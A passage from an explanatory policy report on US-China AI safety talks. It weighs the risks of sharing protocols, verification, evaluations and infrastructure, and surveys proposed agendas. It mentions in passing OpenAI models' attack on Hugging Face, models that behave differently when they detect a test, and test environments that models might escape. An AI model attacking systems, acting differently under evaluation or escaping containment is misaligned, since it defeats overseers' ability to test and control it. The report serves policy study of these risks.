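| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

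Protocols, which are written procedures such as rules for reporting accidents, are the safest area because experts mostly write down what everyone already knows. Bucknall and colleagues include here a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules on what information to share and with whom. The United States and China left these points out of their September texts and could fill that gap at little risk.

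Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The two countries could develop a verification method without revealing new facts about their models. Using the method may be riskier, since an inspector in a data centre could learn about its security. A rival might also build a flaw into the method so that it could cheat later. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

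Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance out of a model, and their techniques can make the model more capable. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks. Tests for biological weapons or hacking also require specialist knowledge that a government would not want to share. Infrastructure is risky because it includes shared computers, which a partner could use to build something harmful.

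These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. A subject can be safe to discuss because little depends on it. The researchers also warn that governments sometimes use common standards to favour their own companies.

The ratings do not rule out the talks on testing that Singer recommends, as long as each side withholds the riskiest details. As a rough rule for what to share, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Rivals have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapon worked.

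### Proposals for the next items

Most of the proposed agendas include weapons that AI could help criminals or terrorists build. The thirteen experts in Kimmel's poll gave some of their highest combined scores for value and feasibility to chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state groups. Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a study of more than 40 policy and company documents that also covers everyday problems such as unreliable systems.

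Asia Society also considers weapons risks the most promising early subject, because neither government wants others to acquire such weapons. It regards hacking as more sensitive, since Washington accuses China of attacking American infrastructure and copying American models. MacCarthy and Schonander would include hacking from the start, along with weapons and AI errors that could damage power grids or other vital systems. The two governments could avoid some of the sensitivity around hacking by discussing how to repair software flaws rather than how to exploit them.

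At a Brookings event in October, Chan proposed "selective sharing" for the AI incident channel, China Daily reported. The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including some that were already public. A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested joint or parallel exercises, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. She worried that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Officials could practise on the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, for example, without revealing anything secret.

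At the same Brookings event, Sheehan suggested technical talks on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on test environments that models cannot escape. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

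The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) proposes a technical working group that could eventually write common standards for high-risk open-weight models. Strict standards would mainly affect Chinese companies, so MacCarthy and Schonander recommend working together on the security of these models without pressing China to stop releasing them.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") that an incident channel helps only once something has gone wrong. He wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. American negotiators would have trouble promising much, because companies take part in the US government's pre-release reviews voluntarily.

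AI Safety in China reports that Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to extend the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers. Britain and France would be easy to include, since they have already made a stronger promise. Russia would be a more valuable addition but has opposed similar language.

In September, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, made one of the boldest proposals. It urged the American and Chinese governments to discuss loss of control over AI and begin talks on slowing its development. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone such limits until the two sides had built some trust. An understanding with China might slow American companies less than their leaders suggest. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that these companies often cite China as their reason for racing, although the strongest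 pressure on them seems to come from one another.
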